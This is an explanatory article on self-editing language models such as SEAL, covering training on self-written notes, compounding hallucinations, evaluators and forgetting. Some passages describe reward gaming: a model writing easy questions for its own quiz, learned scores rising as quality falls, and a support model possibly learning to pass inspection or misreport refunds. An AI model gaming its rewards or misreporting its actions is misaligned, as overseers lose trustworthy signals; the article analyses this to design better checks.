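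Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters or more did well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Each model then wrote its own training material, 1,024 short conversations for every item, in one of three forms: paraphrases, implications, or questions with worked answers. Questions and answers worked best. For the larger models, they nearly closed the gap between fine-tuning and prompting in mathematics and coding, but the gap remained wider in the other three subjects. The models also trained on about a thousand conversations to learn a one-line definition that a person could apply after reading it once.

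Park and colleagues also found that the model learned almost nothing when they put the news item at the top of each training conversation. With the item in view, the right answer was already highly probable, so the loss was small and gradient descent had little to correct. SEAL avoids this problem by making each implication a separate training text, although its notes still have to cover whatever the model will be asked.

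More synthetic data from a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tested four existing methods of writing synthetic data, training an 8-billion-parameter model on up to 700 million tokens. None beat retrieving the documents, even when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the data.

SEAL's reading test uses SQuAD, which is a good test of whether information reached the weights but shows little about how well a model generalises. People wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at the passage, and each answer is a phrase from it. A typical question is "Which company runs the ferry?" Park and colleagues ask questions closer to "Could someone have crossed directly the week before the opening?" A model could score well on SQuAD while failing most questions of that kind.

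Some SQuAD questions reverse the order of the passage, so researchers could learn a little more from the existing test. They could sort the 974 questions by whether the answer comes before or after the words the question repeats from the passage, then compare SEAL's accuracy on the two groups. A large gap would mean that SEAL can use many of the facts it learns from its notes in only one direction.

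### Does the skill of writing self-edits carry over?

The 2025 and 2026 work that builds on SEAL does not appear to test whether a model trained to write notes on Wikipedia passages also writes better notes on a software manual, a proof or a machine-learning paper. The original experiments can't answer this question because they used one model for reading and another for the ARC puzzles, and neither was tested on the other's task. Cheong and colleagues let a model write its own templates, but only for SQuAD.

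The closest evidence comes from Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. Their model reads a passage and selects up to ten of its own layers (the successive stages of the network) instead of writing the notes, and a program then updates only those layers. In training, the program tries ten such selections for each passage, keeps the best, and moves on to the next passage with the updated model. The skill transferred from short sequences of documents to longer ones. This is useful, but it is evidence of generalising to more material rather than to new subjects.

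Some transfer seems likely, because part of what SEAL learned was to write more detailed notes, and detail should help with almost any document. But a model without SEAL's training can also write longer notes if asked, so a fair test would need to compare SEAL with such a model writing notes of the same length.

Anything more specific may transfer badly. SEAL's style of small, separate facts suits encyclopedia articles, where the answer to a typical question is a name or a date. But a list of true statements about a proof could leave out how each step leads to the next. For code, the most useful note might be an exercise. In Park's experiments, self-written notes helped most in mathematics and coding.

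An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that notes on a *method* might need to be written differently from notes on facts. They invented "derivatoids", a procedure that transforms formulas roughly as calculus does but by different rules. Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each answer began with a remark identifying the types of function involved. The same remark after the answer didn't help, and neither did remarks written by a language model, although the researchers hadn't refined its prompt. They call these results preliminary. Still, training a SEAL model to list facts wouldn't have taught it that the order of a remark and an answer matters.

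The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could train four copies of a model to write self-edits, each on a different subject (encyclopedia passages, code, mathematics and machine-learning papers), then test every copy on all four. If each copy improved only on its own subject, the outer loop would be teaching it a way of writing notes that suits that subject. The outer loop would be teaching something closer to how to study if every copy improved on all four subjects by more than longer notes could explain.

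### From knowing more to improving AI

Even a model that could take good notes on anything might not get better at AI research. Suppose it absorbs a paper about training on unreliable labels. Later, someone asks it to improve SEAL's outer loop, which has a noisy reward. To benefit from the paper, the model would have to recall the method without a prompt about labels, recognise that a noisy reward is a similar problem, and adapt the method to it. A quiz on the paper would partly test the first step but not the other two.

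Recall may be the easiest part to fix. In Calderon's tests, GPT-5 and other reasoning models could reproduce some facts in context but not state them on demand, and they recovered 40–65% of these by reasoning before they answered. A model doing research would have plenty of time to reason. The derivatoid experiment also gives some encouraging evidence that a model can adapt what it has learned, since the model did about as well on combinations of rules that it had never seen together as on familiar ones. However, these rules were small and well defined, and the model was told to apply them. Recognising that a paper on labels is relevant to a problem with rewards is much harder.

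Sceptics argue that models are weakest at this sort of leap. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. This would explain why a model can excel on a hard test but make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

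The evidence above supports the part of the argument about efficiency. A person who learns who composed a piece can immediately say what that composer wrote, without a thousand practice conversations. The argument is less convincing as a claim about what models can ultimately do. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about when certain systems of polynomials can be inverted, is false in three or more dimensions. Nobody knew the counterexample beforehand, so the model could not have been trained on it. The mathematician Terence Tao, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

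The mathematical results show that models can produce important work that goes beyond anything in their training data, which refutes the view that they only recombine what they have read. But the results don't show that models learn efficiently. Sutskever's comparison concerns how much training a model needs, and his first student might also solve a famous problem. The results also don't show that the ability extends to questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, such as which research direction will have produced useful results in two years.

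The second issue, inefficient learning, is more serious for self-editing models. A large laboratory can make up for it with millions of practice problems. A model that edits its weights after reading one paper has only that paper and whatever it can write about it, and these are the conditions in which today's models generalise worst. Better generalisation would therefore help self-editing more than it would help most other ways of improving AI.

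AI systems can already do some research on training methods. One chapter of Yang's thesis covers absorbing small collections of documents, and another covers AI-designed AI, in which models propose research ideas and an automated system carries them out. According to the thesis, AI can search more configurations of learning algorithms than human researchers could by hand. But the two projects are separate, and we still lack an experiment in which absorbing documents makes a model better at the research.

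### A result that would count

Such an experiment could start with a model that learns to write self-edits on encyclopedia passages and news, with no technical material. It would then absorb a set of machine-learning papers published after its pretraining ended. Finally, it would try to improve some small training runs, and the researchers would measure how much less computing each run needed to reach a fixed standard. They would compare it with four other versions of the same model:

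| Version of the model | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| No new papers | Measures what the model could already do |
| Self-edits on equally technical papers about something else | Checks whether any technical text would help as much |
| The relevant papers, with notes from a fixed set of human instructions | Checks whether learning to write self-edits added anything |
| The relevant papers in the prompt | Shows how much the model can do with the papers in front of it |

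Every version that trains on notes would need the same total computing budget, including a share of the computing used for the outer training. SEAL's two rounds on SQuAD took 1,500 inner loops, and the same computing could produce many ordinary notes. Tang and colleagues' seven fixed instructions would be a suitable baseline, since they outperformed SEAL once there were enough notes.

The research tasks would also have to be absent from the self-edits. The researchers could choose the tasks after the weights were final, then search the notes for any mention of them or their solutions. For example, if the model had absorbed the paper on unreliable labels, a good task would be to make the noisy reward in a SEAL-like loop more reliable. The researchers would have to reject that task if they found a note such as "this method also works for noisy rewards", because the model would only have to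 remember the note.

Suppose the model with no new papers and the one that studied unrelated papers both cut the computing needed for the training runs by 10%. The model with notes from fixed instructions cuts it by 12%, the self-editing model by 16%, and the model with the papers in its prompt by 18%. If those differences held up over many papers and tasks, the self-editing model would have turned reading into better research, and its practice on encyclopedia passages would have helped it do so in a field it had never practised on. If the self-editing model instead managed only 12%, the same as with fixed instructions, the papers would have helped, but learning to self-edit would have added nothing. If it did well on a quiz about the papers but still cut computing by only 10%, it would have learned their contents without getting better at improving AI.

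## How can a model avoid training itself on its own errors?

When a model trains itself on its own notes about a document, it also learns any mistakes in those notes. A hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) in a chat misleads one reader without changing the model's weights, but in a self-edit it becomes training data. The model may then repeat the false statement to every user and rely on it when writing notes on the next document.

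### How a false sentence gets through SEAL

Suppose the last paragraph of the ferry article mentions that an earlier service closed in 1998. SEAL prompts the model for implications derived "directly or indirectly" from the text, which encourages it to go beyond what the text says. The model writes 20 lines, of which 19 are true and one falsely claims, "This is the first ferry to connect the two ports."

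The program fine-tunes a copy of the model on all 20 lines. The loss measures only how well the copy predicts each line, not whether the line is true, so the false line gets as much training as the others. Next, the program quizzes the copy. SQuAD has about five questions per passage, and if each one tests a different line, there is a three-in-four chance that none tests the false one. Suppose none does, and the copy gets four questions right, the best score of the five self-edits. The program then trains the original model on this self-edit, including the false line, as an example of good note-taking.

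The grading is a sensible way to test whether the model has learned the answer, but it doesn't penalize most false statements. Zweiger and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to compare each answer only with the reference answer, to use no outside knowledge, and to ignore extra details that don't affect correctness. If the copy names the right company and adds that the company was the first to run the route, the answer passes even if that detail is false.

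A false line can lower the score only if a question tests it, and a lucky guess may raise the score, so the reward favours notes that make many claims. Reinforcement learning did make SEAL's notes more detailed. If 3% of lines are false, a 20-line note has a 46% chance of containing at least one false line, and a 40-line note has a 70% chance. The SEAL paper doesn't report how many statements in its self-edits were false.

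### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model starts with true statements, derives a new set from them, then derives another set from those, for ten rounds. In each round, 3% of the true statements lead to a false one, and anything derived from a false statement is also false. After ten rounds, about 74% (0.97¹⁰) of the statements in the final set are true and about 26% are false.

With a checker that examines each new statement once and removes nine out of ten new errors, only about 0.3% of statements go wrong unnoticed in each round, and about 3% are false after ten rounds.

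These figures assume that the error rate stays the same, that a false premise never leads to a true conclusion, that the checker never rejects a true statement, and that each statement is derived from only one earlier statement. If every new statement instead combines two independent ones, 61% are false after five rounds without the checker, and about 9% with it.

If the model instead returns to the original article in every round, each note is one step from the source and the false share stays near 3%. The number of steps from the source therefore matters more than the number of rounds. SEAL does fairly well here because it trains on the passage along with the notes. A design is risky when the model reads a document, discards it, and builds on what it remembers.

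Writing many notes about the same passage also partly protects the model from its own errors. If it makes a mistake in five notes out of a hundred, the correct version outnumbers the mistake in the training data. But if the model misreads the passage the same way every time, more notes only repeat the error. This problem differs from model collapse because the model's output could stay varied and still be wrong.

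### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when the training data contain no errors. Generating a valid statement is in some sense harder than recognising one, because a generator implicitly has to judge every statement it might produce. They express this as a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

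The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would put a statement in the wrong pile if they were used to sort a mixture of half valid statements and half errors. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is small for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies, and pretraining tends to keep it small. When both of these terms are small, a model whose probabilities misclassify 10% of the mixture will produce errors nearly 20% of the time.

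Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, because when many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing altogether. The fare missing from the ferry article is similar, since a model can easily write a plausible price.

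Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". SEAL's quiz uses the same kind of scoring.

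"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for errors in the question itself. If a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, an error loses nine points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, tested a simple remedy on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

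Discarding some true statements to remove false ones looks like a better tradeoff for self-edits. A model could write its notes twice and keep only the lines that match in both versions. Losing a true line does little harm if other lines cover the same fact, whereas a false line may mislead the model for a long time. This method still wouldn't catch a misreading that the model makes both times.

### True notes can cause false answers

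Even a self-edit that contains no false statements can make a model hallucinate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions and answers, and varied how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned new facts slowly. As it learned them, it started to get questions wrong that it could previously answer, and its accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned.

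In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on new facts. When they stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably got right before. After 50 passes over the data, it correctly answered only 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but mainly because the model hasn't yet learned most of the new facts, so it doesn't suit a self-edit meant to teach the model those facts.

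*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a better remedy, called self-distillation. The researchers first trained small open models on 8,000 familiar facts and 8,000 new ones, and accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 percentage points. They then added a second term to the loss, which penalises the model for departing from the probabilities that an earlier snapshot of it gave. This cut the drop to about two points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA, which SEAL uses for its updates, protected the old facts much less well.

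To find out why learning new facts can cause errors about old ones, researchers taught a model facts about invented places. After the model learned that a city called Bergadena is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, a million new facts did almost no damage. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones, and is evidence against the network simply running out of room. The interference is a problem because most documents worth learning from are about people and places with ordinary names.

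*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used made-up biographies to show that the mixture of facts in the training data matters too. When every fact of one type was new, such as every person's university, accuracy on familiar facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material did serious damage if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same type. A self-edit about a single article is close to this case. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training undid much of the damage, and a self-editing system could easily do the same.

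### How often do current models hallucinate?

The answer depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains that the test's hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

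In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed two versions of Google's Gemini 4 with the lowest rate, 4%. The next lowest was LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be large to abstain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%.

A model's hallucination rate differs from the percentage of its answers that are false. The rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 4% rate gives two wrong answers and abstains 48 times, so about 4% of its answers are false. A model that answers 79 correctly and has a 40% rate gives about eight wrong answers, so nearly 10% of its answers are false. The second model knows far more, but notes it wrote from memory would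 need more checking.

Self-edits should be easier, because the model writes them with the source in its prompt. A closer comparison may be Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions that models get right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Neither test measures note-taking, so the 3% error rate in the example above is only an assumption. People could measure that rate directly by checking a sample of self-edits line by line against the passages.

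### What can check the model's work?

Better training can reduce the number of false statements, but something still has to catch the rest. The ranking of evaluators by Chen and colleagues runs from the hardest to fool to the easiest:

| Evaluator | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Whether each step of a proof follows from the last | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
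| Tests and running code | Whether a program works in the cases tried | Faults in cases that nobody tried |
| Learned judge | Almost any text | Errors that the judge also makes, and text that exploits its biases |
| The model's own confidence | Anything, at almost no cost | Any mistake that the model is sure of |

The most reliable evaluators can check the fewest kinds of claims. A proof checker, for example, cannot determine whether a ferry service closed in 1998. A learned judge can give an opinion, but it has biases. Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. Other work they cite found that when a model is trained heavily to raise a learned score, real quality improves at first and then falls while the score keeps rising.

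Self-assessment is the weakest check because the same weights produce both the statement and the judgment of whether it is correct. Chen and colleagues describe a study of models trained on rewards based on their own confidence. These rewards were systematically too high for confident mistakes, so training reinforced the errors that the models were least likely to flag.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that discover new algorithms, rely on the top two kinds. This fits the link Chen and colleagues noticed between reliable evaluators and strong self-improvement. The link doesn't prove that the evaluators caused the improvement, since mathematics and programming also have clear goals and endless practice problems. The ten-round self-criticism experiment is better evidence, because a single outside check restarted progress.

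Outside checks can work without a proof checker. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by the Chinese company Meituan. The model trains on corrected versions of its own mistakes, but a separate frontier model finds the mistakes and helps prepare the corrections, and a person approves every release. In simulated conversations, the system checks the order records to see whether the model really issued a refund, regardless of what it told the customer.

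Over five rounds of training, the share of the model's conversations that inspection judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it replaced. Accuracy in the simulated tests rose much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%, possibly because the model partly learned to pass inspection, which also supplied the training signal. But customer satisfaction also improved, from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, so at least some of the gain was real, though the training loop relied on a lot of outside help.

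### Can a model write its own exam?

SEAL's evaluator is between a test and a learned judge, because people wrote the questions and reference answers and GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers. For documents without questions, Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own questions while it can still see the text.

A reasonable way to check whether information in a document has reached the model's weights is to have the model write an answer key with the document in its prompt, then use the key to mark answers it gives from memory. This is better than asking the model how confident it is, because the key should be much more accurate than the answers. SEAL's model understands the SQuAD passages well when they are in its prompt, but after training on its notes it answers only 47.0% of the questions correctly from memory.

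When the model writes its own questions, the reward can't show whether the document is true or catch a misreading that affects both the notes and the questions. If the model thinks the new ferry is the first to connect the two ports, it might ask "Had a ferry connected these ports before?" and give the answer "No". The copy would then earn a point for repeating the mistake. A reward based on human questions would probably have missed this error, but this one reinforces it. If the model overlooks the last paragraph, it may write neither a note nor a question about it.

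The model could also learn to write easy questions. SEAL rewards improvement over the score before the update, so asking things the model already knows wouldn't help. It would do best to ask questions that it can't answer beforehand but can easily answer after reading one particular note. For example, if a note said "The ferry is blue and white", the model might ask for the ferry's colours in almost the same words. The score would go up every time, even if the model had learned nothing else from the article.

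This could happen even if nobody rewarded the questions directly, because the same weights write both the notes and the questions, and training on successful notes could change the questions too. The incentive would be much stronger if the designers also rewarded the model for questions that led to high scores.

A frozen copy of the original model could write the questions before it sees any notes, and a different company's model could answer them from the document. The program could then discard any questions on which the two disagreed. Cheong and colleagues used a similar separation, in which the model chose its own study strategy but an outside judge decided whether the strategy worked, using questions written by humans. The disadvantage of a frozen copy is that it doesn't improve along with the model it tests.

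SQuAD would suit this test because it already has human-written questions. Researchers could train one SEAL model with those questions and another with questions it writes itself, then test both on human-written questions about new passages. If the second model's score rose on its own questions but not on the human-written ones, it would have learned to write easier questions.

### Does hallucination have to be solved first?

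This problem may be impossible to solve completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that the practical goal would then be to manage hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. These claims are compatible, since a model that can't answer everything correctly can still decline to answer. A self-editing model can likewise leave a doubtful line out of its notes.

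A self-editing model can tolerate some hallucination, but checking each statement only once isn't enough in the long run, because it only slows the accumulation of errors. In the earlier example, 3% of the statements were false after ten rounds with the checker. After 100 rounds, 26% would be false, the same share as after ten rounds without it.

The outcome is much better if the system also rechecks what it learned earlier. Suppose 3% of the true statements become false in each round, and an audit then corrects a fixed fraction of all the false ones, old and new. The false share levels off when the audit corrects errors as fast as the model makes them. That level is about 0.3% if the audit corrects 90% of the false statements each round, about 3% if it corrects half, and about 21% if it corrects 10%.

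The audit must be able to find every kind of error, though. If one error in ten is of a kind it always misses, those errors accumulate however often it runs, and the false share again reaches 26% after 100 rounds. An independent evaluator is therefore important, because a model that checks its own notes is likely to miss the same errors twice, while the original document, a database or a running program can reveal them. Developers could estimate how much an audit misses by having people check a random sample of the statements it passed.

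Recursive self-improvement also needs an evaluator for proposed changes to the system, and this is harder. Suppose 5 out of 100 proposed changes would help, and the evaluator accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. On average, it accepts 4.5 helpful changes and 9.5 useless or harmful ones, so only about a third of the accepted changes help. If the easy improvements run out and only 1 proposal in 100 would help, that share falls to about 8%. The evaluator would have to improve just to keep the share from falling.

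Current models are not very good at judging research proposals. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which twelve frontier models judged 1,099 proposals based on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models were consistently too optimistic about whether the research was sound. Running the experiment is a better check when it takes an afternoon, but some research directions take years to prove useful.

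## Can a model keep learning without losing what it knew?

A self-editing model that reads the news would have to absorb thousands of articles one after another. Each update changes weights that the model also uses for other things, so learning from an article could make it slightly worse at French grammar. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. Researchers have since found many ways to reduce it but have tested most of them on only a few updates in a row.

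### Why new learning damages old

A database keeps each document in its own place, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many things at once. Let *L*_old be the loss on what the model already knows and *L*_new the loss on a new article. One step of gradient descent on the article moves the weights by −η∇*L*_new, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the old loss by

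Δ*L*_old ≈ −η (∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new)

The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the old and new material require mostly the same changes, the sum is positive and the old loss falls too. If they require opposite changes, the old loss rises. The training program calculates only ∇*L*_new, which isn't enough to determine whether the old loss is rising or falling.

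If the model's weights are at a minimum of the loss on old tasks, the gradient of that loss is zero and the first step does very little harm. The damage grows roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum. Ten equal steps in one direction do about a hundred times as much damage as one step, and ten in unrelated directions do about ten times as much. A single edit that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence that a long series of edits will be harmless.

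Forgetting becomes a problem when a model learns material one piece at a time. Pretraining mostly avoids this by mixing its material, so that the updates serve the whole collection. SEAL's many-passage test mostly avoids it too, because the model trained on notes about 200 passages together.

### Eight passages in a row

Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving SEAL eight passages in sequence. For each passage, the model wrote a self-edit, a program updated the weights, and the researchers retested the model on every passage so far. Scores on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, but they didn't collapse.

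SEAL's training does not reward the model for retaining what it knew. The outer loop scores a self-edit only on the passage it is about, so a self-edit that teaches the model one passage scores just as well if it makes the model forget five others. Zweiger and colleagues also chose the inner loop's learning rate, the second highest of the five they tried, for its results on single passages. The decline is therefore a baseline for retention, not the best a self-editing model could achieve. The researchers suggest penalising self-edits that lower scores on earlier passages, or restricting updates to directions that do not affect existing knowledge.

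Even a slow decline puts a limit on what a model can accumulate. Suppose each edit adds one unit of knowledge and erases 1% of what the earlier edits stored. After *n* edits, the model holds

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01

If each edit adds one unit of knowledge from a new article and erases 1% of what the model already knew, the model holds about 63 units after 100 edits and 99 after 500, and never exceeds 100. Near that limit, the model still learns every new article, but each edit erases almost as much as it adds. Reducing the loss to 0.1% per edit raises the limit to 1,000 units, and 0.01% raises it to 10,000.

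SEAL's test uses eight passages, too few to measure losses this small. At a loss of 1% per edit, the model would lose about 7% of what it learned from the first passage by the end of the test. That would lower a score of 47% by about three points, which is about the size of most of the test's standard errors. A loss of 0.01% per edit would be undetectable, although the two rates would have very different effects over thousands of edits.

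### Training on old material as well

The most direct remedy, replay, puts the missing part back into the loss:

*L*_total = *L*_new + λ*L*_replay

*L*_replay is the loss on a sample of old material, and λ sets how much it counts. The gradient now takes account of both.

Replay, which mixes old material into the new training data, can preserve much of what a model knew even in small amounts. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on short reasoning puzzles, such as working out which room the milk is in after several people have carried it around. They replaced between 5% and 25% of the training data with general text. A share of 5–10% was enough to maintain the model's average score on eight general benchmarks, but its score on school mathematics fell until the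 researchers added some mathematics to the replayed text. Because replay protects what the old material covers, and nobody can list everything a language model can do, some abilities may be left unprotected.

Another difficulty is that most companies don't publish their training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, avoided this by having the model write its own replay material. Given only the marker that begins a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced text like that in its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial and an essay on Cinderella. They then trained the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with a penalty that kept its predictions on the self-written text close to those of the original model. This almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

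The penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's predictions, worked equally well on text borrowed from another model's training data. When the researchers instead trained on the borrowed text in the ordinary way, the model forgot more than it did with no replay, possibly because it had two new things to learn.

Marek and colleagues also tested a sequence of tasks, though on a model with only two million parameters. It learned to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort the digits, and add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one, but it forgot nothing when it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had written itself.

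Replay can't help a model that has no room left. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2–4 bits per parameter. They trained a model with six million parameters on so much English and Spanish text that it was nearly full, and any further improvement in its Spanish then made its English worse. A model of the same size that had seen far less text could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

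Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain SEAL's forgetting. At 2 bits per parameter, its model could store 14 billion bits. Even if pretraining left only 1% of that capacity free, the model would have room for 140,000 passages, assuming each contains 1,000 bits of new information.

A better objection is the amount of computation replay requires. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that replay doesn't scale, because a model with more experience has more to rehearse. If a model rehearsed every earlier article once for each new one, 2,000 articles would require about two million rehearsals. It could rehearse a small random sample each time, but then each old article would come up less often as the number of articles grew.

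### Staying close to the old model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that they could predict forgetting without any old material by measuring how much training changes a model's answers on the new task. The larger the KL divergence between the original and trained models on that task, the more the model forgets. Pari is also one of SEAL's lead authors.

The group trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. At the same level of performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their other abilities. Reinforcement learning makes the good answers a model already gives more likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers from another source, which may be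 very different from its own.

A small experiment with images separated the effect of the training method from the effect of the size of the change. A network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Many sets of answers were therefore correct, and the researchers worked out which was closest to what the network already did. Supervised fine-tuning on that set caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the best measure of how much the weights had changed explained only 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

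Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, found a similar pattern when they trained the same three-billion-parameter model on 23 datasets. Both groups used fairly small models, and *RL's Razor* acknowledges that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

SEAL's outer loop probably does little damage by this standard, because it trains the model on its own successful notes. It is harder to keep the inner loop's changes small. If a model gives a correct answer with probability *p*, the smallest change that makes it always correct, as measured in the group's proof, is −log *p*. That is 0.7 for a maths problem the model solves half the time, and 6.9 if it would name the right ferry company only once in a thousand attempts. A new skill often has many acceptable forms, so training can settle on the one closest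 to what the model already does, but a new fact usually has only one right answer, which the model may have been very unlikely to give.

Reinforcement learning also has almost nothing to reward when the model nearly always gets the answer wrong. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, offer a way around this. A copy of the model acts as a teacher and has a worked example in its prompt. The student, which has no example, writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each word towards the teacher's. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets guidance on every word. (This differs from the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to reduce hallucination, in which the teacher was an earlier snapshot with no extra information.)

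A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to answer science questions, use tools and do medical reasoning, one after another, and kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on a skill fell as soon as training moved on. The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation and takes four times as long, and some forgetting remains. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by seven points in a 14-billion-parameter model and by four points in the seven-billion-parameter model, but did worse in a three-billion-parameter model.

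Koh and colleagues adapted the method for small models by using a somewhat larger model from the same family as the teacher. The teacher rewrites each worked example in its own words, a program discards rewrites with wrong answers, and the small model trains on the rest. For models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on new material rose from 34.2% to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1% for the original self-distillation. The average on 14 tests of older abilities fell by 1.1 points, about half as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. This is useful for models that run on phones, but it can't be used for the most capable model in a family, because there is no larger model to teach it.

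### Checking each edit before keeping it

A system could also accept an edit only if it passes a test. *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds such a test to SEAL's code. Before merging each edit, a LoRA adapter, into the original weights, a program measures how much it damages the model's knowledge of earlier material. If the damage exceeds a set limit, the program scales the adapter down until it passes, or rejects it if even a small fraction of it does too much harm.

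The researchers compared three measures of damage: accuracy on questions about earlier passages, the model's confidence in its own answers, and KL divergence. They ran each experiment 12 times with different passages, making eight edits to a seven-billion-parameter model each time. The gate based on accuracy did best. It shrank 41 of 84 adapters and rejected none. After the eight edits, the model answered about 38% of the questions correctly, up from 33% before any edits.

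The paper reports this as a 40% improvement, but that figure is the sum of the gains on eight passages, which averaged about five points each. The results also don't include a run without a gate, so we can't tell from them how much the gate helped.

The stricter of the two KL gates left the model 2.5 points below where it started. The gate rejected 17 of 84 adapters, and the model missed whatever it would have learned from them. This is consistent with the finding that large KL changes predict forgetting, since a model that never changes forgets nothing, but it shows that keeping changes in outputs small is a poor goal by itself.

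A gate can also count a correction as damage. If a new company takes over the ferry, the model should stop naming the old one, but the gate's test may still contain the old answer. Replay and KL penalties have the same weakness, because they preserve old answers whether or not they are still true. A system that learns from the news would need to update its tests and replay material along with its weights.

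### Changing fewer weights

If forgetting happens because new and old knowledge share weights, another approach is to have them share fewer. Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one of the ordinary layers. The memory has a million slots, and the model reads only a few dozen to about a hundred of them for each token. To teach the model a fact, a program finds slots that the fact activates often but general text activates rarely, then updates only those. Search engines use a similar calculation to find words that distinguish a document from others.

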